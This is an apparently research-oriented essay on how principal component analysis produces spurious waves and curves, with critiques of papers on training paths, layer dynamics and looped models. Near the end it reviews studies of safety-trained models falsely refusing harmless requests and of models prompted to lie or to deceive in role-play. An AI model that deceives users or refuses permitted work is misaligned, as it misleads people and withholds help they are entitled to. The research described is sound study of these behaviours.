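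*The purposeful drunkard* (Vaintrob, 2025) plots random walks after PCA. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random, a 250-point walk in 25 dimensions looks suspiciously orderly, and a walk in 500 dimensions gives a clean curve. Language model activations crowd together, so they have fewer effective dimensions than nominal ones, but a few dozen are enough for the first components to look smooth.

Testing the components on held-out data does not expose the artifact. Cosines computed from half the coordinates of a random walk will fit the other half about equally well, because both halves have the same correlations over time. Cutting the series in half in time is more useful. If the series is a random walk, the components of each half explain the same shares of the variance as before, but each wave spans half as many steps, as with the false cycle that detrending produces.

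### Weaker memory and steady drift

PCA also gives waves for AR(1) noise. Once the series is stationary, the covariance between two time points depends only on the lag, so each row of the covariance matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) explains that multiplying by such a matrix is equivalent to applying a filter. Sine waves keep their frequency under a filter, so they are eigenvectors of the matrix, except for distortions near the ends. The argument also applies to data ordered in space. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates principal components to Fourier waves in physical systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a grid.

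The table gives calculated values for a series of 32 layers in high dimension, for a random walk and for settled AR(1) noise with $\phi = 0.8$.

| Component | Random walk: explained variance | Random walk: period | AR(1): explained variance | AR(1): period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 64 layers | 25% | 40 layers |
| 2 | 15% | 32 layers | 18% | 27 layers |
| 3 | 7% | 21 layers | 12% | 19 layers |

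White noise would have about 3% of its variance in each of 31 components. An AR(1) series has 55% of its variance in three smooth waves, so it looks strongly structured by comparison.

The waves become harder to see when the series is much longer than its memory. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps of AR(1) noise at several values of the coefficient $\phi$. At $\phi = 0.9999$, the plots were almost identical to those of a random walk. They began to differ visibly at $\phi = 0.999$, and at $\phi = 0.9$ the curves were unrecognizable. When memory is short, neighboring components have nearly equal variances, so small chance differences mix their cosines.

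Drift has the opposite effect and makes the first component dominate. Suppose every step also includes the same fixed vector, whose length is $\mu$ times the typical length of the noise in one step. Over $n$ steps, the drift adds $\mu^2 n/2$ times as much variance as the noise. In a 32-layer series, a drift a quarter as long as the noise doubles the total variance and raises the first component's share from 61% to about 80%. Over 1,500 training steps, a drift less than 4% as long as the noise has the same effect.

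The second component remains a full cosine because a full cosine is orthogonal to a straight line. A curved path in the first two components is therefore weak evidence for or against drift. The first component's explained variance is more informative, since a value well above 61% suggests that the path keeps moving in a consistent direction. This inference is reliable only with many dimensions, because when there are few, the share can exceed 61% by chance.

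### Smoothness and small shifts in time

In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn named such waves phantom oscillations and traced them to two common properties of data, smoothness and shifts in time or space. Neural recordings usually have at least one of them. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) compare PCA of smooth signals to a filter that keeps low frequencies. Very different datasets can share the same slow fluctuations and so have similar principal components. As an early example, they cite PCA of natural images, which also gives Fourier waves.

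Smoothness covers the random walk and AR(1) noise. Shifts work differently, since they can produce waves from a single event that never repeats. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, give a short derivation. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, at its own strength $a_i$. Without shifts, one component describes all the neurons. Now let neuron $i$ respond a little early or late, by a time $\tau_i$. For small shifts, a Taylor expansion gives

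$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

The second term adds a component shaped like the derivative $z'(t)$. The derivative of a bell is positive while the bell rises and negative while it falls, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. The next term adds the second derivative, which changes sign once more.

For a Gaussian bell with standard deviation $s$ and random shifts with standard deviation $0.3s$, the derivative component has about 4.5% of the variance of the leading one. In recordings from monkeys that compared two vibrations, Kobak and colleagues found that the second and third decision-related components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. They consider the extra components likely artifacts because the neurons came from different recording sessions, in which responses began at slightly different times.

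When copies of a signal are shifted by large random amounts, their principal components are sine waves, whatever the original signal looks like. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built a random step function of 250 values and made 1,000 copies, shifting each by a random amount and wrapping values that fell off one end around to the other. The principal components of the copies were sines and cosines. Because all shifts are equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, which makes sine waves eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The same artifact can arise when a researcher aligns rollouts at an event, such as the start of the final answer, but the real change comes a few tokens earlier in some rollouts than in others.

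Researchers in other fields have also run into this problem. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* recounts a case from genetics, where a 1994 book reported periodic patterns in the principal components of human genetic variation. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens explained how PCA of spatial data produces such patterns. In economics, *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) warns of a related problem when analysts apply PCA to many persistent series at once.

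### Paths through training

In 2016 Eliana Lorch proposed visualizing how a neural network learns by saving its weights throughout training, running PCA on the saved copies and plotting the path in the first few components. The plots showed oscillations that were hard to explain, including Lissajous curves. Two years later, Hao Li and colleagues noted that most of the variance in such paths lay in the first two components. PCA of a random walk also produces these oscillations and concentrates most of the variance in the first two components.

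Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared real training with the random walk. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. They recorded the weights at every step during the first, middle and last 1,500 steps, and every 100 steps over the whole run. To make PCA feasible, they projected the weights onto 30,000 random dimensions, which roughly preserves distances.

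The plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. Explained variance also followed the random-walk pattern, except that the first component explained more than it would for a random walk, with the largest excess at the end of training. In the plot of the second component against the first, the ends of the parabola turned slightly outward. Drift produces this shape because the first score keeps moving at a steady speed while the second levels off. The excess variance in the first component is therefore evidence that training moved in a consistent direction, but the parabola itself is not.

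By contrast, a linear classifier trained on small images followed a path that was at first more directed than a random walk. By the middle of training, the path was closer to AR(1) noise, except in the first component, as expected when weights fluctuate around a minimum. The random-walk null is therefore useful even when it is wrong, because the way a path departs from it can show what kind of process produced it.

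Changes in step size also affect the plots. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear regression with 10,000 weights on artificial data and found that its training steps shrank exponentially. A random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate gave very similar plots. A long straight stretch at the start of a training path may therefore reflect only the larger early steps.

Vaintrob describes being misled by such a plot while studying, with Nina Panickssery, a network that adds numbers on a clock face. They used a sampler that explores the weights around a trained solution by taking random steps guided by the loss. All their large-scale measurements suggested that the sampler was unbiased, but its path in the first two components was a smooth curve, so they concluded that it must still be biased in some hidden directions. Vaintrob later plotted a plain random walk the same way and got a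 similar curve. According to the post, others have seen such curves when plotting activations by layer and interpreted them as one behavior that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that when the pull toward the minimum varies between directions, the directions with the weakest pull dominate the PCA and behave like a random walk. An unbiased sampler can therefore trace a smooth curve if it has not run long enough to explore those directions. The curve could be a reason to run the sampler for longer, but it does not show that the sampler is biased toward any particular direction.

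One reply to Vaintrob's post suggests a permutation test, which breaks up the correlations in the data and compares the explained variance before and after. Reordering whole vectors would not change the explained variance, because PCA ignores their order. Shuffling each coordinate separately lowers the explained variance of the first components, but it would also do this for a random walk.

### When a turning point is real

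Another commenter on Vaintrob's post warned against dismissing every Lissajous curve. The commenter argued that if a process develops in stages, the first component tends to act as a "developmental clock" that tracks the process's progress instead of the number of steps. The turning point of the second component then tends to fall at the middle of development, which may be far from the middle of training. The commenter had partly worked out a proof and had seen the pattern in several systems, but advised readers to treat the idea with caution.

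Suppose a network stays in state A for the first 10% of its checkpoints, in state B for the next 30% and in state C for the rest, and that the moves from A to B and from B to C are equally long and at right angles. PCA of these three points places B at the extreme of the second component, so the path turns between 10% and 40% of the way through training. A random walk with equal steps always turns at 50%. A researcher can distinguish these cases by checking whether the turning point stays at a fixed fraction of the run or moves with a measurable event.

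Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) offer this kind of evidence in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to predict $y$ from $x$ after seeing earlier $(x, y)$ pairs in the same sequence. In each sequence, $y$ was a linear function of $x$ plus noise, with coefficients drawn from a fixed set of tasks. The set held from 1 to 32,768 tasks, depending on the run, and one further run drew new coefficients for every sequence.

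Two known methods solve the problem. Ridge regression estimates the coefficients from the pairs and works for any task. The other method compares the pairs with a memorized list of the training tasks. It is more accurate on those tasks and worse on new ones. With an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers first came close to ridge regression and later moved to the memorizing method.

Carroll and colleagues took each model's 8,192 predictions on a fixed set of sequences at 2,203 checkpoints and ran a single PCA on all 24 runs together. They computed the two known methods' predictions separately and added them to the finished plot, so these reference points did not affect the components. In the intermediate runs, the path bent toward the ridge solution before turning toward the memorizing one.

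A joint PCA of several runs is less prone to phantom oscillations than a PCA of one run. In high dimension, 24 unrelated random walks from the same starting point would have only about 7% of their variance in the first two components, because each walk moves in different directions. The observed figure was 27.5%, so the runs shared directions of change, although any group of models learning similar tasks would probably do so.

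The timing of the turns is stronger evidence. All runs had the same length and the same checkpoints, so an artifact of the series length would make them all turn at about the same step. Instead, the second component turned at about the point where each run's error on new tasks was lowest, which was step 2,570 of 150,000 for the run with 16 tasks and step 14,700 for the run with 128. Carroll and colleagues also measured the distances between each model's predictions and those of the two known methods. Neither these distances nor the error on new tasks depends on PCA. They cite the research on Lissajous curves and say they treat the turns as meaningful only because the error on new tasks agrees with them.

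The exact shape of the paths is less reliable. About two thirds of the checkpoints were evenly spaced, and the rest were concentrated early in training. The curves looked quite different with only the evenly spaced checkpoints. PCA gives more weight to periods with more checkpoints, so the checkpoint schedule affects which changes look important.

### Numbers arranged along a curve

The same waves can appear when vectors are ordered by the value of a concept, such as a number. Suppose a model represents each number by a vector, and the vectors for 40 and 41 are more alike than those for 40 and 60. PCA will then tend to give a first component that rises with the number, a second that rises and then falls, and a third that is S-shaped. Plotted on these three components, the vectors look like a twisted ribbon.

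The vectors do lie along the curve, but this doesn't show that the model uses the waves or that their periods mean anything. A curve can still be useful because it lets a single linear readout peak at a middle value, whereas along a straight line the readout can only rise or fall steadily with the number.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a curve has meaning in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They trained a small transformer to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number was a separate token with its own learned vector, so the model started with no information about which numbers were neighbors. After training, the first three principal components of these vectors formed a helix that followed the order of the numbers. Models whose vectors were better ordered along the first component made smaller errors on nuclei outside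 the training data, although all the models fitted their training data extremely well.

They give two reasons why the components are not phantom oscillations. The first is that relatively few components recover most of the model's accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the leading components of any smooth series reproduce most of that series. Keeping them would preserve much of the accuracy even if the waves came only from smoothness.

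Their second reason is stronger. Phantom oscillations form a regular sequence, in which each component has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance. The proton vectors break this pattern, because their third component separates even numbers from odd ones. For a random walk over 118 proton numbers, the wave that alternates at every step would come last and explain about 0.01% of the variance. The even–odd split also has a physical basis, since protons and neutrons form pairs that make a nucleus more stable. But this argument supports only the even–odd split, so a slow helix could still come partly from smoothness.

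Interventions test the helix directly. Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to the vectors, changed one of its parameters at a time and observed the model's predictions of binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus apart:

- Lengthening the helix by 20% shifted the predicted energy per particle by a roughly constant amount.
- A larger radius sharpened the arc that the predictions form as the number of protons or neutrons changes, and a smaller radius flattened it.
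- Doubling the number of turns doubled the number of arcs.

These results show that the model's predictions depend systematically on the helix's shape, which no plot of components could establish. However, the fit covered only the part of the data that looked most like a helix, and Kitouni and colleagues say that their understanding is still incomplete.

They also varied the training. The helix appeared only when binding energy was among the properties to predict, so it is not a general result of giving a network ordered inputs. The helix also depended on weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small. Without weight decay, the number vectors still formed a continuous curve but no helix, and the model predicted new nuclei with roughly comparable accuracy. The task can therefore be solved without a helix, although the model that has one relies on it.

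## Curved and rotating paths through a model's layers

Several research groups treat a model's layers as steps in time, following the residual stream from first to last, and report paths that curve, rotate or unfold smoothly. PCA turns almost any persistent series of about 32 points into a smooth curve, so the shape alone is weak evidence. Comparisons between conditions analyzed the same way, and experiments that change the model, are more informative.

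### Rotation in single units

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, applied methods from neuroscience to Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text sample, twice in each of the 32 layers. This gives a series of 64 values for each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates, which they call units.

For each unit, they plotted the activation on the horizontal axis and its gradient, the rate at which it changes with depth, on the vertical axis. They measured the direction of movement $\theta_l$ at each step and converted the summed changes of direction into full turns:

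$$R = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sum_l (\theta_{l+1} - \theta_l).$$

The units made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero when the layers were shuffled. Fernando and Guitchounts liken the loops to unstable periodic orbits, closed paths that a system leaves after even a slight disturbance.

However, any irregular series makes loops in such a plot. The loops are clockwise because a positive gradient means that the activation is rising, so the point moves right in the upper half of the plot and left in the lower half.

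The reported 10.74 turns is about what a random walk would give if the gradient is half the difference between the next value and the previous one, a common default. After the vertical axis is rescaled, each step's direction is the previous one rotated by a quarter turn and mixed with noise, and its correlation with the rotated direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$. The average change of direction is this correlation times a quarter turn, or 1.11 radians. A series of 64 points has 62 changes of direction, which add up to about 11 full turns.

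The shuffled control doesn't rule this out. Recomputing the gradients after shuffling gives about 15 turns, because the shuffled series reverses more often. A result near zero suggests that the activations and gradients were shuffled after they had been computed, which breaks the link between a gradient and the next movement. A random walk would also differ from that control, so a better null would be a random walk, or persistent noise matched to each unit, run through the same calculation.

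### Curved paths and displaced states

Fernando and Guitchounts also ran one PCA on all layers and samples together. In the first two components, the average path curved through the early layers and then straightened, with longer steps toward the end. They did not compare it with a random walk, which would also curve, or with a path whose steps grow with depth, which would also stretch out at the end.

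Fernando and Guitchounts also ran a perturbation experiment, which gives evidence that the plot cannot provide. They replaced the residual stream at a chosen layer with points from a grid in the plane of the first two components, then followed the path through the next 12 half-layers. The paths stayed closer to the original after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23 than after changes at layer 0. Changes at layer 31 had the most drastic effect, but almost no layers remained in which the path could recover. They interpret the recovery as self-correction.

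If each layer's update did not depend on the state it received, a displaced path would run parallel to the original at a constant distance. A plain random walk would therefore not shrink the distance, so a shrinking distance would be evidence of correction. A smaller error than at layer 0 is weaker evidence because it does not show that the distance shrank. The experiment also used a single prompt as its baseline. The grid points had average values in every direction outside the plane, so they may be far from any state the model normally reaches. Fernando and Guitchounts note that subtler changes might have different effects.

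Reducing the number of dimensions can by itself make paths appear to curve and rotate. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, measured the size of this effect in Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model. For each vocabulary token, Quemy averaged the residual stream over all the positions just before that token, which gave 25,268 paths. Quemy then tested whether a path's next step is a linear function of its current state.

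In a space of 16 principal components, a quadratic function predicted the steps better than a linear one at all 12 transitions, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 69%. Quemy then built artificial steps that were exactly linear (apart from a constant and noise) in the full 768 dimensions. After these were reduced to 16 components, the quadratic function again predicted better at all 12 transitions, with an advantage 88% as large as before. In the full 768 dimensions, only about 3% of the step of an average path was nonlinear, compared with 17% for individual states.

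Part of the measured rotation was also an artifact of the reduction. Depending on the layer, 4% to 45% of the predictable movement in the reduced space was rotational. An artificial flow that could not rotate at full width still showed 1% to 23% rotation after the reduction. But a flow built from the network's real linear maps showed 3% to 42%, so the model does produce much of the rotation.

Working in all dimensions avoids this problem, but the choice of null still matters. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) measures the angle between successive updates and counts angles below 80° or above 100°. Real paths have many more of these than paths with random directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all random angles are close to 90°, so any consistent relation between neighboring updates will produce more of these angles than the null does. The average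 cosine of −0.2 that Patrawala and colleagues found between adjacent updates corresponds to an angle of 101.5°, which is above the 100° cutoff. The angles are evidence of dependence between layers, but partial cancellation between updates may be enough to explain them.

### Smooth curves and false refusals

Researchers have also used a smooth path through layers as a measure of a model's health. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies why models trained on safety data refuse harmless requests, such as how to "smash" an exam. Its method, FlowLens, collects the residual vector of each prompt's last token at every layer and runs a single PCA on all of these vectors. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the points for three Llama models formed smooth curves in layer order.

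Liu and colleagues treat this order as a property that safety training disrupts, but they did not test what persistent noise would produce. The plot also reflects how residual vectors grow across layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average length of the residual vector rose from 9 to 942, so its squared length grew about 10,000-fold. Without rescaling, PCA mostly describes the late layers, and the path expands outward because the vectors grow.

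*Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses a suitable kind of null for a different path, which arises when a model compresses text. The null is a random walk that shuffles the lengths of the real steps and gives each step a random direction. For a model with 135 million parameters, the real path needed 13.1 components to reach 99% of the variance, and the random walk needed 14.7. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real path needed 82.8 and the random walk 51.3. The small model's path therefore looked simple mainly because it was a running sum. A null for FlowLens should also keep the step lengths in their original order, because steps grow with depth.

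The comparison between models is better evidence than the curves. Liu and colleagues trained models on the same amount of data with different shares of safety examples. They then measured the cosine between each model's third principal component and that of the model with no safety data:

| Share of safety data | Alignment with the model trained without it | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
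| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.82 | 86% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Smoothness alone doesn't explain the trend, because it would affect all of these models alike. A third component can rotate by chance when its variance is close to a neighboring component's, but cosines stayed above 0.98 for models trained on other specialized data, compared with 0.84 for safety data.

The link to false refusals is less certain. Across all 11 shares of safety data that Liu and colleagues tested, the correlation between alignment and false refusals is −0.94, but both change steadily as the share grows, and any two series that do so correlate strongly. The correlation between their changes from one share to the next is −0.67, which is still suggestive with ten changes. Safety data could affect both independently, so neither correlation shows that the geometry causes false refusals.

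Liu and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that acts on how variance is spread among the components in the middle layers. The score on XSTest, where a higher score means fewer false refusals, rose from 0.51 to 0.86 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.56 to 0.89 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Scores on safety tests also rose, and general ability stayed about the same. The XSTest improvement was measured in the models' behavior, so it does not depend on whether the curves mean anything.

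It is unclear why the method works. The abstract describes the new term as a penalty on concentrating variance in a few components. The formula is minus the share of variance in the first $k$ components:

$$-\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots + \lambda_d},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$ and $d$ is the number of components. Training minimizes the loss, so this term rewards concentration. If the experiments used this formula, they reduced false refusals by strengthening the pattern that the abstract blames for them. Another regularizer of similar strength would show whether the geometry matters at all.

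### A worked example with weight matrices

The weights of neighboring layers can also resemble each other. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) took one direction from each weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B. For matrices that read from the residual stream, they used the first right singular vector, which is the input direction the matrix amplifies most. For matrices that write to the residual stream, they used the first left singular vector, which is the output direction corresponding to that most amplified input.

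For the query matrices, which help determine how much each token attends to others, the average cosine between neighboring layers was 0.82, compared with about 0.0125 expected for random directions. Jeong and colleagues ran PCA on the 32 query directions and found that three components explained 55% of the variance. They compared this with about 10% for 32 independent random vectors and concluded that the directions lie on a low-dimensional surface.

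Independent vectors are too weak a null here because vectors from neighboring layers are already known to be similar, with a cosine of 0.82. The following approximate calculation, which is not in the paper, uses an AR(1) sequence instead. It assumes that vectors $k$ layers apart have a cosine of $0.82^k$ anywhere in the model.

1. Put these cosines in a $32 \times 32$ matrix with entries $0.82^{|i-j|}$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so the total is 32.
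2. Subtract the mean vector, as PCA does. This removes the part that all layers share and lowers the total to 23.5.
3. Find the largest eigenvalues of the centered matrix, which are about 6.3, 4.4 and 2.7.
4. Divide their sum, 13.4, by 23.5. The result is 57%.

Persistence alone therefore gives slightly more than the reported 55%. The same calculation for the other matrices gives:

| Matrix | Average cosine between neighbors | Three components, AR(1) | Three components, reported |
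|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.82 | 57% | 55% |
| Gate | 0.80 | 54% | 53% |
| Key | 0.77 | 51% | 51% |
| Down | 0.70 | 43% | 52% |
| Up | 0.61 | 35% | 42% |
| Attention output | 0.89 | 67% | 76% |

For the query, gate and key matrices, the explained variance adds no information beyond the cosines. For the other three types of matrix, it exceeds the AR(1) null. The gap is clearest for the attention output matrices, where the first component explains 56% of the variance, compared with 36% under the null.

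A steady drift from early to late layers would raise the first component's share, but unequal cosines could too. If one pair of neighboring layers halfway through the model had a cosine of 0 and all the others had 0.92, the average would still be 0.89, but the first component would explain 51% and the first three 76%. Jeong and colleagues describe the plotted path as nearly straight from the first layer to the last, which fits a drift better than a single break. Repeating the calculation with the measured cosine for each pair would help distinguish the two explanations.

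This recalculation does not change the main finding, because the AR(1) null assumes the high cosines. Jeong and colleagues base their case on those cosines and on experiments that remove parts of a network. In a 16-layer network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the average cosine was 0.96 with both residual connections and a standard nonlinear activation. It fell to 0.36 without the residual connections and to 0.26 without the activation.

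Jeong and colleagues also found a likely cause in the residual connections, which send similar error signals to neighboring layers. The gradients of neighboring layers therefore had a cosine similarity of 0.95 before the first weight update, when the similarity of their weights was only 0.04. Without the activation, the weights could rotate without changing the network's output, and their similarity faded. When they blocked most of this rotation, the similarity lasted much longer.

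In a small transformer, removing the activation from the feed-forward part lowered the cosine similarity between gate matrices in different layers from 0.66 to 0.37. Attention value matrices normally have little similarity between layers, but adding an activation to their output raised the cosine similarity of their output directions from 0.04 to 0.47. These measurements involve no smoothing or PCA.

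### Fourier features across layers

*LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fourier transform to detect answers that a model has made up. Its method, HSAD, takes four values from each layer for every coordinate of the hidden vector: the attention output, the residual stream after that output is added, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream after the feed-forward output is added. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 series of 128 values. HSAD keeps the height of each series' tallest spectral peak, excluding frequency zero, and a small neural network uses these heights to classify the answer.

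The order of the four values creates an oscillation in the series even if nothing in the model oscillates. Every second value is a running sum, and the values in between are individual contributions to it, which are usually smaller. If one coordinate of the stream grows steadily from zero while the contributions stay close to zero, the series alternates between small and large values. Its component with a period of two values is then about $\pi$ times as tall as the slowest wave, so the tallest peak would mostly measure the average size of the stream.

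HSAD nevertheless detects hallucinations well. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 92% of the time on TriviaQA, compared with 73% for the best of ten other methods. On TruthfulQA it led by only 82.5% to 81.3%. As with the text detector SpecDetect, the method can classify well even if the signal it analyzes contains no rhythm.

Li and colleagues tested the Fourier step by replacing each peak height with the largest value in the series. This worked less well, but the maximum discards much more than frequency information. The standard deviation of each series would be a closer comparison, and shuffling the 128 positions in the same way for every answer would show whether layer order matters. None of the ten other methods is the same classifier trained directly on one layer's hidden vector, so the gain could come from the labeled training data.

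### Matched pairs

Comparing two conditions that go through the same analysis controls for many artifacts at once. If smoothing or edge effects create a wave, they create it in both conditions, so a difference between them must come from the data. Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, with 25 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence used a word literally and the other used it metaphorically, such as a weight that crushed a box and news that crushed someone's hopes.

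They projected the word's path through the layers onto a single direction and ran a wavelet transform on the resulting series. At each layer, they calculated how evenly the wavelet energy was spread across scales, from single layers to the whole network. The measure is the entropy of that spread:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of energy at scale $j$. It does not change if all the updates grow by the same factor.

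In GPT-2 Medium, entropy was higher for metaphors at layer positions 5 to 13, on a scale from 0 to 24. A test that corrects for searching many positions gave a p-value of 0.007. Four other models, with up to 20 billion parameters, also showed higher entropy for metaphors over a run of early or middle layers. The differences were small. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy was 0.017 higher for metaphors on average within the run, while entropy ranged from 2.2 to 3.1.

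Because the design is matched, edge effects do not account for the difference, but they could still undermine its interpretation as coordination across scales. By Torrence and Compo's rule, an edge affects Morlet wavelet results at positions within 1.4 times the wavelet's scale. At position 9, where the evidence was strongest, only 6 of the 25 scales are unaffected. The entropy therefore depends heavily on how the series is extended beyond the first and last layers, which Chakrabarti and colleagues did with constant values.

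The choice of direction is a more serious problem. They summed the difference between the metaphorical and literal updates over all layers and pairs, then projected the paths onto the result. A word's updates add up to its final state minus its first one, and both sentences in a pair start from nearly the same word vector. The direction is therefore close to the average difference between the final states, so the metaphorical paths end higher along it by construction.

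The significance test randomly swapped the labels within pairs but kept this direction fixed. A fair test would recalculate the direction after each swap, so that it was fitted to the random labels just as it was to the real ones. The published p-values are therefore probably too small. The direction is still more than noise, since in all 25 cases a direction calculated from 24 pairs correctly separated the remaining pair.

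Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided the circularity in one test by applying the direction from the 25 pairs to 200 new pairs from ordinary English texts. Entropy was again higher for metaphors (p = 0.013), but the difference appeared at positions 0 to 4 instead of 5 to 13. It moved to positions 5 to 10 only after they recalculated the direction from the new pairs, which made the test circular again. The non-circular test therefore supports a difference between metaphors and literal uses, but not that it occurs at positions 5 to 13.

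A control with ten pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity showed no significant difference. But it used fewer pairs and a direction derived from the metaphor data, so a null result was more likely. In another experiment, metaphors had higher entropy than literal sentences with the same meaning, but the target words also differed, as in "bolt" and "fast", so the kind of word could explain part of the effect.

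*Curved Inference* (2025) also compares matched prompts, but it measures distances, angles and curvature in the full residual space and needs no fitted direction.

### Directions that reverse

Comparing directions in all dimensions gives the clearest evidence of a change with depth. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge factual statements either honestly or while lying. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for the honest and lying prompts. They then calculated the cosine between the two resulting directions.

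In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9, and were nearly opposite in the later layers. The same happened when the model was prompted to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and in a left-right task that required the model to answer from another person's viewpoint.

PCA appears only in the illustrations, so it cannot have produced the result. Persistence cannot explain all of it either. If two directions started the same and then received independent random updates, their cosine would fall from 1 toward 0 and stay there. A cosine close to −1 requires the two conditions to change in opposite ways.

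This could happen without any special mechanism for rotating a representation. Suppose a layer separates true from false statements along a direction $\mathbf{t}$ with strength $T$, and separates the coming answers "True" and "False" along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{a}$ with strength $A$. An honest model gives the answer "True" to true statements, and a lying model gives "False". The two measured directions are then $T\mathbf{t} + A\mathbf{a}$ and $T\mathbf{t} - A\mathbf{a}$, and their cosine is

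$$\frac{T^2 - A^2}{T^2 + A^2}.$$

The cosine is 0.6 when $A$ is half of $T$, 0 when they are equal, and −0.8 when $A$ is three times $T$. The directions would appear to rotate smoothly as the model moved from judging the statement to preparing its answer. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed its instructions, so the answers in the two conditions were always opposite. Having the model answer with letters whose meaning changes between trials would help distinguish this explanation from a rotation of the truth direction itself.

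They used hallucination as a negative control, because a model that does not know the answer has no fact to transform. True and false statements were harder to separate in that case, and the activations formed curved shapes instead of two clusters. A single direction describes such shapes poorly, so the control provides little evidence about whether rotation was absent.

An intervention connects the reversal to behavior. Yang and colleagues replaced the output of selected attention heads in honest runs with their average output in lying runs. Replacing a few heads in the middle layers moved the answer toward a lie, and the separation between the directions grew along with this effect. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing. The rotation score needs this random baseline because it is the largest drop in cosine between any early and any late layer, so noise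 alone makes it positive. They conclude that the rotation and the lying share a cause, not that one produces the other.

They also followed individual prompts through the layers. A classifier that used each path's position along three directions identified honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy (chance is 33%). Accuracy was 77% on instructions with new wording. The classifier trained on explicit lying still reached 68% in role-play scenarios where the model had a reason to deceive but no instruction to lie, such as acting as a salesperson.

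## Orbits in models that repeat the same layers

A standard transformer uses each layer once, so an analyst cannot lengthen its series of hidden states. A looped (or recurrent-depth) model applies the same block of layers repeatedly to one hidden state. An analyst can run more loops, restart from another state or disturb the state partway, and every loop applies the same rule. Claims about orbits in these models are therefore easier to test than claims about curved paths through ordinary layers.

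Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model named Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers convert the text into an embedding $e$. A block $R$ of four layers then updates a state $s$, which starts as random noise:

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}).$$

Two more layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. The number of loops varied at random during training, averaging 32. The training objective was ordinary next-token prediction, which requires neither orbits nor convergence.

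Geiping and colleagues tracked the states of single tokens from loop to loop. They fitted one PCA to the states of all tokens in a sequence, at every loop, and plotted individual tokens on the first six components, two at a time. Many tokens' states moved to a fixed point, where further loops change nothing. The state of the token "3" in a math question about a 3-egg omelette followed an orbit in all three plots. The state of the token "wrong" in another prompt kept moving in one direction, a pattern they call a slider. They suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic and that sliders might count loops, but the plots cover only a few examples.

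PCA of a random walk also produces waves, but each wave has a different frequency, and even the sixth completes only three cycles, no matter how many loops the series has. A real rotation produces two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, and completes more turns as the number of loops grows. A path that circles many times in the first two components is therefore hard to explain as an artifact, but a single bend is not evidence of an orbit.

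Two other checks support the view that the orbits are real. When Geiping and colleagues restarted the model from several random states, the same orbits, fixed points and drifts appeared, whereas a random walk would take a new route each time. But an arc from ordinary convergence could also reappear after a restart. Geiping and colleagues also measured each state's distance from the state after 128 loops, using all 5,280 dimensions. For some tokens, such as "school", this distance rose and fell instead of shrinking steadily.

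### Eigenvalues of the update

Close to a fixed point $z^*$, a loop acts almost like multiplication by a matrix. Let $\delta_t = z_t - z^*$ be the displacement from the fixed point after $t$ loops, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update at $z^*$. Then $\delta_{t+1} \approx J\delta_t$. If $J$ has a full set of eigenvectors $v_j$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, the displacement is a sum of simple terms:

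$$\delta_t \approx \sum_j c_j\,\lambda_j^t\,v_j.$$

The starting state sets the coefficients $c_j$, and the eigenvalues determine how each term moves.

| Eigenvalue | Motion at each loop | Period |
|---|---|---|
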